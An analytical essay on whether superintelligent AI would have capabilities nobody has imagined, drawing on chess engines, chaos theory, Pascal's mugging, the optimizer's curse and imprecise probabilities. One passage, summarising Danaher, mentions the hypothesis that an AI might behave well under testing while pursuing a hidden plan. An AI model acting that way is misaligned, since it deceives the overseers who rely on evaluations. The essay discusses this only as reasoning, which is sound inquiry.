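The first premise is truer of methods than of effects. People imagined flying long before anyone could do it, and early in the 11th century an English monk, Eilmer of Malmesbury, put on wings, jumped off a tower and broke both legs. But probably nobody then imagined identifying a murderer from a single hair. People also expected things that never arrived, such as an elixir of eternal life. Someone who corrects for the capabilities people failed to imagine, but not for the ones they wrongly expected, will expect too much.

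The second premise limits what we can conclude about greater intelligence. Our brains are almost the same as those of people in the 11th century, but we have nine more centuries of experiments, instruments and written records. So the example shows how much new knowledge can do, but leaves open what a more intelligent mind could do with the knowledge we already have.

Comparisons with other species, like Wolpert's, are meant to fill this gap. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes a chimpanzee that feels safe from humans in a tree because it could never predict arrows, ladders or helicopters. This example does involve a difference in brains, but only the one between chimpanzees and humans. We would need another reason to think there is a similar step above us.

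Most of the disagreement is about the third premise. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that any future inventor, however intelligent, will have to obey physical laws we already know. Energy will still have to come from somewhere, and heat engines will still have a maximum efficiency.

The same physics limits air conditioners. Moving heat from a room at 20°C into outside air at 35°C takes at least one unit of energy for every 19.5 units of heat. A good modern air conditioner moves about four units of heat for each unit of energy, so even a perfect design would still need about a fifth as much energy. An important difference between us and people in 1050 is that we can work out limits like this.

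But the limit applies only to machines that release the heat into the warm air outside. In 2014 engineers demonstrated a panel that stays cooler than the surrounding air in full sunlight, using no power at all, because it radiates heat through the atmosphere into space. This broke no physical law, but someone who had taken the limit on air conditioners as a limit on cooling would have been wrong. (People can of course say that any limit might have a loophole, and the philosopher John Danaher compares such appeals to unknown options with appeals to God's unknown reasons.)

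The conclusion therefore seems right even if we already know every physical law that matters in daily life. We can know those laws without knowing everything that matter can do, just as someone can know the rules of chess without knowing the best moves.

### From something missed to something vast

Suppose one unimagined ability in a thousand would transform the world. If we have missed 100 abilities, there is about a 10 per cent chance that at least one of them is transformative, and if we have missed 10,000, it is almost certain. Judging from the historical record, the number seems large, but we can't tell from it whether the number is closer to 100 or 10,000, or whether one in a thousand is the right share.

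Past gains may also be a poor guide to the gains that remain. In the 11th century, a message from London to Constantinople might have taken two months. Today it takes about 0.03 seconds, more than 100 million times faster. At the speed of light it would take about 0.008 seconds, so it can get at most about four times faster.

Some abilities are further from their limits. Nobody knows of a comparable ceiling on how well a mind could design drugs or negotiate a treaty. Arbital rightly suggests that we may be unable to put a low upper bound on how well a strongly uncontainable agent could do, but being unable to rule out a huge advantage isn't a reason to expect one.

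### Less direct evidence

Processes with very little intelligence can find surprising solutions. *Rich domain* describes an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to produce a clock circuit. Such algorithms repeatedly vary a set of designs and keep the best. This one turned the transistors into a radio instead and got its clock that way. If blind variation can find an option that engineers overlooked, there are probably many such options, even for ordinary problems. But the algorithm only found a new way to do something engineers could already do.

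People also underestimate what other people can do. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For "Magic" Is Pretty Low* lists human feats that look impossible. Trevor Rainbolt correctly guessed that a photo of nothing but blue sky came from Indonesia, and Stephen Wiltshire drew New York on a sheet nineteen feet long after 20 minutes in a helicopter. Commenters object that these are narrow, practiced skills and that Rainbolt's video shows only his best guesses. These objections seem fair, and the feats are weak evidence about what general intelligence can do. They are still good evidence that our sense of what is impossible is unreliable.

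The absence of visible aliens may count slightly against the most extreme abilities. If some possible technology let a civilisation cross the galaxy very quickly, it would be more surprising that we have seen nobody. But if we are alone in the galaxy, we would see nobody either way. Suppose the chance that we are alone is 52 per cent, the figure from Sandberg and colleagues' full model. Suppose also that, if we are not alone, the chance of seeing no sign of anyone is 50 per cent if no such technology is possible and 10 per cent if one is. Seeing nobody should then lower a 10 per cent credence that the technology is possible only to about 8 per cent.

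### What superhuman systems have found

Chess programs offer a chance to see what a mind much better than ours does differently. The forum post on forecasting superintelligence examines AlphaZero, a program that learned chess in 2017 by playing against itself, without any human games to study. Within 24 hours it could crush Stockfish, then the leading program. But the post finds its play surprisingly familiar:

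- It rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries and found no secret shortcut to winning.
- Its internal calculations included many human concepts, such as which side has more valuable pieces.
- Experts could follow most of its moves, and many of the others made sense once they had played out a few variations.
- It lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish.

The post also estimates that a grandmaster should reliably beat AlphaZero if AlphaZero starts without its queen. A pawn is worth about 200 rating points, so losing a queen should lower AlphaZero's rating from about 3,500 to about 1,500, compared with 2,500 for a grandmaster. This assumes that a pawn keeps the same value under such a large handicap, which nobody had tested. From all this, the post infers that a superintelligent adviser would mostly do what we already do, only better. If someone asked it to build a fusion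 power plant, for example, it would start from known approaches and still need experiments.

This is evidence against the idea that greater ability always looks like magic. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* points out that strong programs can even have weaknesses a beginner could spot. But chess has no unknown rules to exploit, and people had studied it for centuries before these programs appeared. Chess can show whether a better player finds moves we missed, but not whether it finds moves we couldn't recognise as good without learning new facts about the world.

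A commenter on the post thinks other games suggest a different trend. A perfect tic-tac-toe player does exactly what we expect, AlphaZero is mostly familiar, and the best programs for the board game go are stranger. Sotala (2016), in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, notes that professionals watching AlphaGo considered some of its moves creative and novel. If richer domains produce more surprises, the real world should produce more than any game. This trend is plausible, but three games are too few to estimate how many more surprises to expect.

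Some AI results from 2026 are a better test, because experts had worked on the same problems for years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. This cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version from 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Cryptographers had already proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack if someone could find it efficiently, so they could understand this option even though they had missed it. The model also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher, after at first dismissing the task as impossible. It found the improvement in a week, and two researchers who were not cryptographers needed nearly a month to check it. In November, a system built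 on another Anthropic model proved a 2009 conjecture about the limits of quantum computers. Aaronson (2026) writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that he has not yet understood the proof of his own conjecture, but that other experts have. He thinks humans would very likely have found a proof with some more years. Blanc, Docter and colleagues (2026), in *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*, explain it in four main steps and connect each to earlier work. Less than three weeks later, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), Aaronson wrote that people might need years to understand the newest AI solutions. These results show that experts miss options and that understanding can lag well behind discovery, but not that there is anything experts could never understand. They are also not a random sample of what such systems could do, because humans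 chose the problems and the form of the answers.

### Limits from chaos

A task leaves little room for improvement if humans already do it almost perfectly or if no mind could do it well. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that chaos makes many predictions too hard for any mind, because small uncertainties in a chaotic system grow exponentially. For example, detailed weather forecasts for more than about ten days ahead are less accurate than historical averages.

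AI Impacts, the research group that published their essay, illustrates the point with a simplified game of pinball. A ball moves without friction between three round discs, each 2 cm in radius and at least 5 cm from the others. The aim is to keep the ball bouncing between them.

1. Suppose the ball's path is off by a tiny distance of d centimetres. The ball hits the disc at a slightly different point, where the surface is tilted differently by an angle of at least d/2, measured in radians.
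2. A change in the tilt of a surface changes the direction of the rebound by twice as much, so the ball leaves at an angle that is off by at least d.
3. By the time the ball has travelled 5 cm to the next disc, its path is off by at least 5d.
4. Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least 5, and 12 bounces multiply it by 5¹², or about 244 million.

An error the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, grows to 2.4 cm, which is more than the radius of a disc. Quantum mechanics prevents anyone from making the starting error much smaller, because fixing the ball's position more precisely makes its speed less certain. So no mind can predict the ball for more than about 12 bounces. If a launcher is accurate to a tenth of a millimetre, the prediction fails after three or four bounces, and making the launcher a million times more accurate adds only about nine more bounces.

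Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. AI Impacts explains that professionals avoid the chaotic part of the board. They catch the ball with the flippers and send it up a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. In the discussion of *superintelligence is not omniscience* on the forum LessWrong, a reader similarly argues that a superintelligence asked for a plan would choose one that didn't depend on predicting unpredictable things.

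This reply seems right for most goals. A casino can't predict where a roulette ball will land, but it reliably makes money. A mind could also control an event instead of predicting it, for example by saying when a volcano will erupt and then triggering the eruption itself.

Chaos can make some abilities impossible for any mind, however capable, and we should give those abilities a very low credence. Heninger and Johnson think that chaos in the brain probably makes some human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate precisely over long periods. But chaos limits humans too, and we have still managed to build cities and cure diseases. To show that more capable minds could do little that humans can't, someone would have to argue that humans have already found nearly all the patterns predictable enough to be useful, and chaos theory doesn't establish that.

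### Two older assessments

The technology writer Kevin Kelly published a sceptical essay, *The AI Cargo Cult*, in *Wired* in 2017. *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, the version on his blog The Technium, objects to treating intelligence as a single scale. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no human could do, but that doesn't make it cleverer than us. Kelly expected engineers to invent new ways of thinking that exist nowhere in biology. He therefore agreed that there are abilities nobody has imagined, and doubted only that they would together produce a mind better than ours at everything.

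This correction is useful, and people still defend versions of it. The philosophical paper *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* argues that excellent performance on one kind of task doesn't justify assuming broad abilities elsewhere, and that surprising errors don't show that a system lacks outstanding general intelligence.

Kelly also asked what evidence there is that the limit of intelligence lies far above humans, and why we couldn't already be at the maximum. In 2017 it was already hard to maintain that humans were at the maximum in chess. A human brain also has to fit in a skull and run on about 20 watts, while a machine doesn't. That is a reason to think machines could exceed human intelligence, but not a reason to think they could exceed it by a lot.

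His best argument is against what he calls "thinkism", the belief that only a lack of intelligence holds back progress. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about subatomic particles, and experiments on living cells can't run faster than the cells' own processes. The argument applies much better to the air conditioner, which depended on centuries of experiments, than to mathematics. The proof of Aaronson's conjecture, for example, required no new measurements.

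In a review first written in 2016, Sotala asks whether the limits on prediction leave much room to improve on human experts. He accepts that the limits are real but sees no reason to think humans are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting tournament in which the best amateurs, known as superforecasters, outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified information. The superforecasters' forecasts 300 days ahead were more accurate than other participants' forecasts 100 days ahead.

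Sotala suggests that a machine could go further because people can follow only a few causes at a time. According to research he cites, human mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors and six steps, while computer models can handle thousands of variables. A machine could plausibly improve on the best forecasters this way. But the tournament shows only that some people forecast much better than others, and forecasting three times as far ahead is a useful gain but not a vast one.

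He also argues that whether something is predictable depends partly on who is trying to predict it. Weather forecasting was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories and instruments. Someone who had judged the weather unpredictable before then would have been wrong about the next day's rain, though forecasters still can't predict whether it will rain on a particular day a year ahead.

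## What goes wrong when unimagined capabilities are assumed

Past failures of imagination are a good reason to believe that unimagined capabilities exist, but they don't justify assuming one whenever an argument would fail without it. People who do this tend to make a few recognisable errors, and people who refuse to allow for unimagined capabilities at all make a different one.

### An explanation for everything

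Theologians have long argued about a version of this problem. If God is all-powerful and perfectly good, it is hard to see why there is suffering that serves no purpose. The philosopher William Rowe gives the example of a deer that suffers in a forest fire with nobody there to see it. He argues that we can't think of any greater good that requires this suffering, so there probably isn't one, and that this counts against God's existence. Sceptical theists reject the inference from what we can't think of to what probably doesn't exist. They say that God would know of goods and evils beyond our understanding, and that we have no grounds for thinking the ones we know about are representative.

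Critics say that this defence has unacceptable implications, as Danaher explains in *Why AI Doomsayers are like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters*. Suppose you find a child tied to a tree in the woods, bleeding and close to death. Obviously you should call an ambulance. But if we can't tell whether the deer's suffering serves some greater good, we can't tell whether the child's does either, and a rescue might prevent that good. The defence may also undermine the arguments for God's existence, because they rely on claims about what God would do.

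Danaher finds the same pattern in the argument that an advanced AI's good behaviour during testing is no evidence of safety, because the AI might be following a plan its testers can't recognise. We can take the spreading doubt as a sign that this sort of argument has gone wrong, or accept the doubt and become far more cautious than the person who raised it. Danaher suspects that people debating superior minds set an absurdly low standard for which possibilities deserve this much weight.

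Under Bayes' rule, an ability that could explain any outcome gets very little support from a particular one. Suppose a Vermeer disappears from a gallery of 100 paintings. One suspect is a thief with a buyer for Vermeers, who would have taken that painting with a probability of 0.5. Another is a being with powers beyond human conception, which might have taken any of the 100 for reasons we can't guess, so the probability that it would take the Vermeer is 0.01. The choice of painting is therefore 50 times more probable if the thief is guilty.

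Sometimes it is right to distrust appearances, though. If a chess grandmaster leaves her queen undefended, it is probably a trap, even if her opponent can't see how it works. The opponent knows that grandmasters want to win and rarely lose a queen by accident. That is no reason to distrust every move, since a beginner who leaves her queen undefended has probably blundered. Anyone who appeals to an unimagined ability likewise needs a reason to distrust appearances in that case that doesn't apply equally to every other case.

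A bare appeal to "unknown unknowns" doesn't show that the unknown matters much in a particular case. The same reasoning would imply that nobody will ever solve tic-tac-toe, which people solved long ago. If two people disagree about how much the unknown matters, repeating that it is unknown doesn't help. It might help to say why it should matter a lot in this case, for example by citing the record of similar forecasts. Forecasts of what society will be like in a hundred years have a very poor record, while forecasts of eclipses have an excellent one.

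### Unknown dangers and unknown protections

People who appeal to the unknown often have only one kind of unknown in mind. Torres (2016), in *A New Doomsday Argument*, points out that a chipmunk can't understand supernovae or asteroid impacts, and doesn't know that it is ignorant of them. Human brains are also products of evolution, so there may well be dangers that we can't conceive of. Torres argues that the roughly two million years humans have survived don't show how likely such dangers are, because we could only find ourselves on a planet that had survived, however common catastrophes are. Torres concludes that we should raise our estimate of the chance of extinction, whatever it is now.

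This reply removes a reason to think unknown dangers are rare, but it gives no reason to think they are common. Nor can it be right to raise an estimate "whatever it happens to be", because someone who had already allowed for unknown dangers would have to raise theirs again every time they read the argument.

The chipmunk also doesn't know about things that protect it. It has no concept of a nature reserve, or of the spacecraft that NASA crashed into an asteroid in 2022 to test whether people could deflect one. Humans have always depended on the ozone layer, but physicists discovered it only in 1913.

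Unknown protections could offset unknown dangers, so someone who has considered only known dangers need not raise their estimate of extinction risk. A defender of Torres could say they must, because the chance of dying from something else can't be negative. If the chance of extinction is 10 per cent from known dangers and, independently, 3 per cent from unknown ones, the total is 12.7 per cent. But if unknown protections prevented three in ten of the catastrophes we expect, known dangers would contribute only 7 per cent, and the total would be 9.8 per cent, slightly less than the original 10.

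Unimagined capabilities might be more likely to harm society than to help it. Most random changes to a working watch make it worse, and human society is much more complicated than a watch. But unlike a watch, a society can repair itself.

In *Cluelessness*, Greaves examines when claims like "the unknown dangers and protections cancel out" are justified. Suppose you stop to help an old lady across the road. This delays both of you by a few seconds, and then other people you meet. Some of them will conceive different children as a result, and everything those children do will be partly a consequence of your decision. These effects will probably matter far more than the help you gave.

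The later effects almost certainly won't actually cancel out. If each one is like a coin toss that adds or subtracts one unit of good, the total will on average be about 80 units from zero after 10,000 effects and about 800 units from zero after a million.

Unforeseeable effects can still cancel out in expectation. You have no more reason to think that helping the old lady will lead to the birth of a tyrant than that walking past her will, because your evidence bears on both actions in the same way. Each unforeseeable effect therefore contributes equally to the expected value of both actions, so you can choose between them by considering only the effects you can foresee. Greaves accepts that this argument relies on a form of the principle of indifference, but thinks the principle is much less of a problem here than its critics suppose.

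This reasoning stops working once there are specific considerations on both sides. Greaves calls such cases complex. For example, a new antibiotic would save lives now but might encourage resistant bacteria later. Swapping "approve it" and "reject it" would change the evidence, so we can't argue from symmetry that the good and bad effects are equal. (Some people conclude that we should suspend judgment in such cases.)

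Unknown dangers and unknown protections don't have this symmetry either. We aren't comparing two actions that could swap places, and nothing in our evidence suggests that the dangers and protections are equally common or powerful. Torres needs evidence about the balance between them to justify raising the estimate, and anyone who claims that the two cancel out exactly needs it too.

### Pascal's mugging

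In Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009), a mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet. Pascal always maximizes expected utility and thinks twice as many happy days are always twice as good. The mugger claims to have magic powers and promises to reward him. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep his word.

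Pascal values the contents of his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days in exchange. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at 10⁻¹⁶. His expected gain is 10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶, or 100 happy days, minus the one he gives up, so he hands over the wallet.

Earlier in the conversation, the mugger offers 20,000 livres, and Pascal refuses because he doubts the man has that much money. Magic removes this obstacle. An ability that nobody has conceived of has no known limits, so people can attach any payoff to it.

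Yudkowsky named the problem in a 2007 post, *Pascal's Mugging*, and later argued in *Pascal's Muggle* that Bostrom's numbers are too small to show how serious it is, because Pascal could give the mugger a credence below 10⁻¹⁸. The difficulty comes from numbers that are enormous but easy to describe, such as a googolplex, which is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. Suppose the mugger's whole story takes 1,000 binary digits to describe, and each digit halves our credence in it. The credence is then about 10⁻³⁰¹, and multiplying a googolplex by it removes only 301 of the 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

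Readers of the 2007 post objected that the mugger might just as easily do the opposite of what he says. With Bostrom's numbers, suppose Pascal thinks the mugger is 99 per cent as likely to give him the 10¹⁸ happy days for refusing as for paying. The difference in probability is then 10⁻¹⁸, so paying gains him one expected happy day, exactly what the wallet is worth. If the mugger offers ten times as much at the same probabilities, Pascal should pay. The objection works only if the two probabilities are equal, or get closer to equal as the offer grows. But the mugger's promise is presumably slight evidence that he rewards people who pay.

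### Expected utilities that don't exist

The problem goes well beyond muggers, as de Blanc proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007). He considered an agent that gives some credence to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence, as Solomonoff's prior does. If the agent's utility function is also computable and has no limit on how large its values can be, the expected utility of any action it hasn't already tried is undefined. The proof goes roughly like this:

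1. List all the hypotheses as computer programs. The agent's credence in them may shrink very quickly as we go down the list, but de Blanc assumes that some computable function stays below it.
2. The largest number that any of the first n programs eventually produces grows faster than any computable function of n. (If a program could calculate a ceiling for these numbers, we could use it to write another program on the list that exceeded the ceiling.)
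3. So, infinitely often, a hypothesis has a utility so large that multiplying it by the agent's credence gives at least 1, or at most −1.
4. Expected utility is the sum of these products. A sum can't settle on a value if infinitely many of its terms are that large.

For example, suppose the credences are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, … and the utilities are +2, −4, +8, …, so that their products are +1, −1, +1, …. The running total then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

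In *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc extended the result to an agent that acts repeatedly and learns as it goes. If the agent's utilities have no limit in either direction, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, not even positive or negative infinity, so the agent can't use expected utility to choose between paying the mugger and keeping its money.

He suggested several solutions, including considering fewer hypotheses, and thought the simplest might be to bound utility. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) supports bounding utility. It proves that a similar agent has a best policy if its utility function is continuous. In the paper's setting, where each step has finitely many possible actions and observations, a continuous utility function is always bounded.

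### Limiting values or penalising claims

Suppose Pascal decides that no outcome can be more than a million times as good as one happy day. If he thinks an offer has a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honoured, then even the best possible offer is worth only 10⁻¹⁰ happy days to him, so he keeps his wallet.

But with this limit, Pascal must regard a billion happy days as no better than a million. This is hard to accept if the days belong to other people, since one person's suffering matters no less when many others are happy. The limit is also arbitrary. If Pascal had set it at 10¹⁸ instead of a million, he would have paid. And he has changed his values to solve what looks like a problem with his beliefs.

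Pascal could instead keep his values and lower his credence in the mugger's promise as the stakes grow, as the philosopher Peter Baumann suggested. *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* objects that the mugger would use the same magic however much he promised. If he can produce 10¹⁸ happy days, producing 10²⁰ is not obviously harder.

The economist Robin Hanson has a better argument for a penalty. Suppose the mugger says that paying him will give one happy day each to N strangers. Very few people can decide what happens to N others. In a population where one person has this power over everyone else, any given member has about a 1 in N chance of being that person. Pascal should therefore start by dividing his credence by N, which exactly offsets the size of the promise.

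| Strangers who would benefit | Expected days with no correction | With a limit of a million | With Hanson's penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 1 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10¹⁸ | 100 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 10³⁰ | 10¹⁴ | 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻¹⁶ |

The penalty also avoids de Blanc's result, because it makes credences shrink faster than his first step allows.

In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky shows that assigning a claim an extremely low prior can make people impossible to convince. A mugger who has promised to save a googolplex lives tears open the sky to prove his powers. His victim still doesn't believe him, because overcoming a prior of one in a googolplex would take more than 10¹⁰⁰ binary digits of evidence, and human eyes take in only about a million per second. Later, a colleague shows the victim some simple equations that perfectly explain dark energy. He rejects those too, because they imply that humanity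 could have a googolplex descendants, which would give people alive today more influence than he considers plausible.

The penalty affects what people believe more than what they do. Suppose the mugger promises to help 10³⁰ strangers, and Pascal sees evidence that is 10²⁰ times more probable if the promise is genuine. His credence rises only from 10⁻⁴⁶ to 10⁻²⁶, but the expected benefit is now 10,000 happy days, so he should pay even though he remains almost certain that nobody will benefit. Yudkowsky finds this state of mind odd but knows of no better prior than one that penalises both complexity and influence. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* also describes penalising large claims as the most promising way to justify refusing the mugger, but says that this would still allow some long shots.

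The penalty seems preferable to the limit, because we doubt that the mugger can do what he says, not that it would be good. But Hanson's argument applies only to claims that a few people have unusual influence. It isn't a reason to doubt that an unimagined ability exists if many people could use it, each with a modest effect.

### Taking rough estimates at face value

Even estimates about ordinary things can mislead when they rest on little evidence. Suppose one restaurant has three reviews, all with five stars, and another has 200 reviews that average 4.75. Most people would trust the second restaurant more. GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), by the charity evaluator's co-founder Holden Karnofsky, argues that people forget to consider the amount of evidence when they compare estimates of how much good something would do.

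The website BeerAdvocate handles the problem by adding ten imaginary reviews to each beer, each with the site's average score of 3.66. If we did the same for the restaurants, the first would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

Karnofsky generalises this with bell curves. Suppose we expect a value of 0, with a standard deviation of 1, and then see an estimate of 10. By Bayes' rule, we average the two figures, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance (the square of its standard deviation). If the estimate's error has a standard deviation of 1, the two get equal weight and the answer is 5. With a standard deviation of 3, the answer is 1, and with 10, it is about 0.1.

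This also gives Karnofsky a reply to the mugger. If someone claims that an action has a value of X, and the claim is so rough that its error also has a standard deviation of X, the adjusted value is X/(X² + 1). More extravagant claims should therefore move us less. A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1, and a claim of 1,000 is worth about 0.001.

That conclusion depends heavily on the bell curve, which gives values above 10 a probability below 10⁻²³ from the start. A heavy-tailed prior such as the Cauchy distribution looks similar in the middle but gives those values a probability of about 3 per cent. With that prior, the adjusted value levels off at about 0.95 as X grows, instead of falling towards zero.

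### The best of many guesses

Rough estimates cause more trouble when people choose the highest one. Suppose three projects are all worth exactly 0, and our estimates of them have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of the three will be about 0.85 on average, so whoever picks that project should expect to be disappointed by 0.85. With 30 projects, the expected disappointment is about 2. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006.

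If the projects really do differ in value, the highest estimate is more likely to belong to the best one, and the disappointment is smaller. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give these figures for three projects, having found that an error in their original simulation made the problem look too mild:

| Gap between the projects' true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of choosing the best |
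|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

The curse is worse when some estimates are much rougher than others. A reader of Luke Muehlhauser's post *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins. The first box contains 50 coins and is labeled correctly. The other nine each contain 45, but their labels are off by random amounts and range from 36 to 60. Anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins instead of 50.

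Speculating about unimagined capabilities is a bit like choosing among these boxes. People can suggest any number of possibilities, all the estimates are rough, and the most impressive possibilities get the most attention. This can happen even when nobody writes down a number. As Coverage Critic (2019) notes about choosing charities, informal thinking can also involve uncertainty, bias and something like optimization.

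Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior before comparing the estimates. The statistician Andrew Gelman recalls in *The optimizer’s curse* (2026) that a paper he co-wrote and published a year later than theirs used the same kind of method.

But someone has to choose that prior, and for unfamiliar things it is another guess. Suppose a company claims that an untried way of designing drugs would be 10,000 times faster than current methods, and that its estimate has a standard deviation of a factor of 100. If we expect new methods to be no faster than current ones on average, with a standard deviation of a factor of 10, our best guess is that the method is about 6 times faster. If we raise our prior's standard deviation to a factor of 100, our best guess becomes 100 times faster.

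Karnofsky admits this. BeerAdvocate never justified using ten imaginary reviews, and its rankings changed dramatically when it apparently reduced the number. For charities, he says, it isn't clear which reference class should supply the average. But someone who leaves out the prior and takes the company's figure literally is still assuming one. They are acting as if every order of magnitude, however extreme, was equally likely before they heard the figure, which is a much stranger assumption than either of the others.

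The objection is weakest when there are many similar cases with known results. BeerAdvocate can look up its average score, and a drug company could check how previous methods turned out. Nobody can do this for abilities that haven't been conceived of. We can be fairly confident that we should lower an impressive estimate of such an ability, but not about how much to lower it.

### Ruling out too much

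In 1835 the philosopher Auguste Comte declared that people would never learn the chemical composition of the stars. About 25 years later, Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen identified elements in the sun from dark lines in its light. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed getting useful power from atoms as "moonshine", and nine years later a reactor was running in Chicago.

Both men were right about the limits of the methods they knew, but wrong to assume that every possible method shared those limits. Nobody could fetch a sample from a star, and splitting atoms by firing particles at them, as Rutherford did, uses more energy than it releases. Someone who assigns a probability near zero to anything they can't explain makes the same mistake, as does the victim in *Pascal's Muggle* who rejects the dark energy equations.

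Lists of failed predictions that something is impossible leave out the predictions that held. In 1775 the Paris Academy of Sciences announced that it would no longer examine perpetual motion machines or attempts to square the circle, that is, to construct a square with the same area as a circle using only a compass and straightedge. Nobody has built a perpetual motion machine since, and in 1882 Ferdinand von Lindemann proved that squaring the circle is impossible. His result is more trustworthy than Auguste Comte's claim that we could never learn the chemical composition of the stars, because it covers every possible construction, including those nobody has thought of.

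### A safety margin without belief

People can prepare for an unimagined capability without believing it exists. Engineers do something similar when they build a bridge to carry more than the heaviest load they expect. Suppose they think there is a 2 per cent chance that something they haven't considered will overload the bridge, and a collapse would cost $100 million. Extra strength that would prevent this is worth up to $2 million, even though they are 98 per cent confident the bridge will never need it.

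The size of the loss is a reason to spend money, but it isn't evidence that the loss will happen. If the engineers raised their credence to 20 per cent because a collapse would be so terrible, they would be counting the loss twice, and would be willing to spend $20 million.

The case for a margin also differs from the mugger's argument because 2 per cent is not a tiny probability. Danaher similarly suggests that a 5 or 10 per cent chance of human extinction may be enough to justify taking a danger seriously, but that an infinitesimal chance is not. There is no sharp line between the two, and it may be hard to say which kind of chance unimagined capabilities present. A precaution that takes little money or effort is easier to justify, because it is worth taking even at lower probabilities.

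Some precautions work against a whole class of unknown methods. Cryptographers often recommend 256-bit keys even where 128 bits would defeat every known attack. A newly found symmetry in HAWK, a proposed signature scheme, made breaking its smallest version about 2²⁶ times easier. A shortcut of the same size against a cipher with a 256-bit key would still leave an attacker with about 2²³⁰ steps. In AES, a 256-bit key requires 14 rounds of scrambling instead of the 10 used with a 128-bit key, which adds roughly 40 per cent to the work of encrypting a message. It can be sensible to accept this extra work even if you think such a shortcut probably doesn't exist. But the longer key wouldn't help against a method that broke the cipher completely.

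Other precautions have drawbacks that are as hard to foresee as their benefits. Banning a new kind of research might prevent a danger nobody has thought of, but it might also keep people from discovering a protection they will need later. A reserve of food or money is easier to justify, since it would help in many emergencies and people can still use it if none happens.

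## Giving a range, or no estimate at all

The bridge engineers put the chance of an unexpected overload at 2 per cent, but they might be unable to say why they chose 2 and not 0.5 or 10. They could instead say that the chance is somewhere between 0.5 and 10 per cent, and decline to narrow it further. A collapse would cost $100 million, so extra strength would be worth between $500,000 and $10 million. They can know, without settling on a figure, that they should buy it at $300,000 and refuse it at $12 million. If it costs $2 million, they can't decide from the range alone.

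### Credences without a single number

An imprecise credence is a belief represented by a set of probabilities instead of one number. Mahtani's handbook chapter *Imprecise Probabilities* mentions picturing the set as a group of avatars, each with a full set of precise credences. The range for a claim runs from the lowest probability any avatar gives it to the highest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* gives the usual rule for learning, which is to update every member of the set separately by Bayes' rule.

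The three even spreads over R, the speed of the fastest possible mind relative to the best human, form a simple set. Their medians for R range from 2 to 500,000, and their credences that R is above 1,000 range from 0.001 to 0.999. If someone then builds a mind that does the task ten times faster than the best human, the medians range from 20 to 500,000 and the credences from 0.01 to 0.999. The new evidence narrows both ranges only slightly.

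The philosopher James Joyce thinks a set like this often represents ignorance better than a single number, which commits us to too much. Suppose we know nothing about how common an unknown sense is among deep-sea fish, and spread our credence evenly over its frequency, as Laplace did. We must then give a probability of exactly 17/101 that fewer than 17 of the next 100 species will have it, which is very slightly more than the chance of rolling a six. Joyce used the same figures for a coin of unknown bias, and doubted that anyone's evidence could justify such a specific claim.

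The statistician Peter Walley explained the range in terms of prices. The lower end is the most you would pay for a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true, and the upper end is the least you would accept for selling one. Someone with a precise credence of 0.5 that a coin will land heads will buy at 49 cents and sell at 51, whether they have tossed the coin a thousand times or never seen it. Someone with a range can make both trades on a familiar coin and decline both on an unfamiliar one.

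Sometimes we should give a single probability rather than a range, despite our ignorance. In Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session, a questioner raises another of Joyce's examples. An urn contains coins with one black side and one grey side, and for every coin biased towards grey, another is equally biased towards black. We don't know the bias of the coin we draw, but our credence that it will land grey should be exactly 1/2, because we know the biases in the urn are symmetrical.

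Anthony DiGiovanni, whose essays on unawareness rely heavily on imprecise credences, accepts this verdict. His own test for what belongs in the set is informal. He would set credences as anyone else does, but include every candidate whenever choosing among them seems arbitrary. He admits that this makes the ends of the range somewhat arbitrary too, but argues that giving a vague boundary is still more honest than giving a single point, which adds precision the evidence doesn't support. He also stresses that the range isn't a guess about where some true figure lies, since there may be no figure that more thought would reveal.

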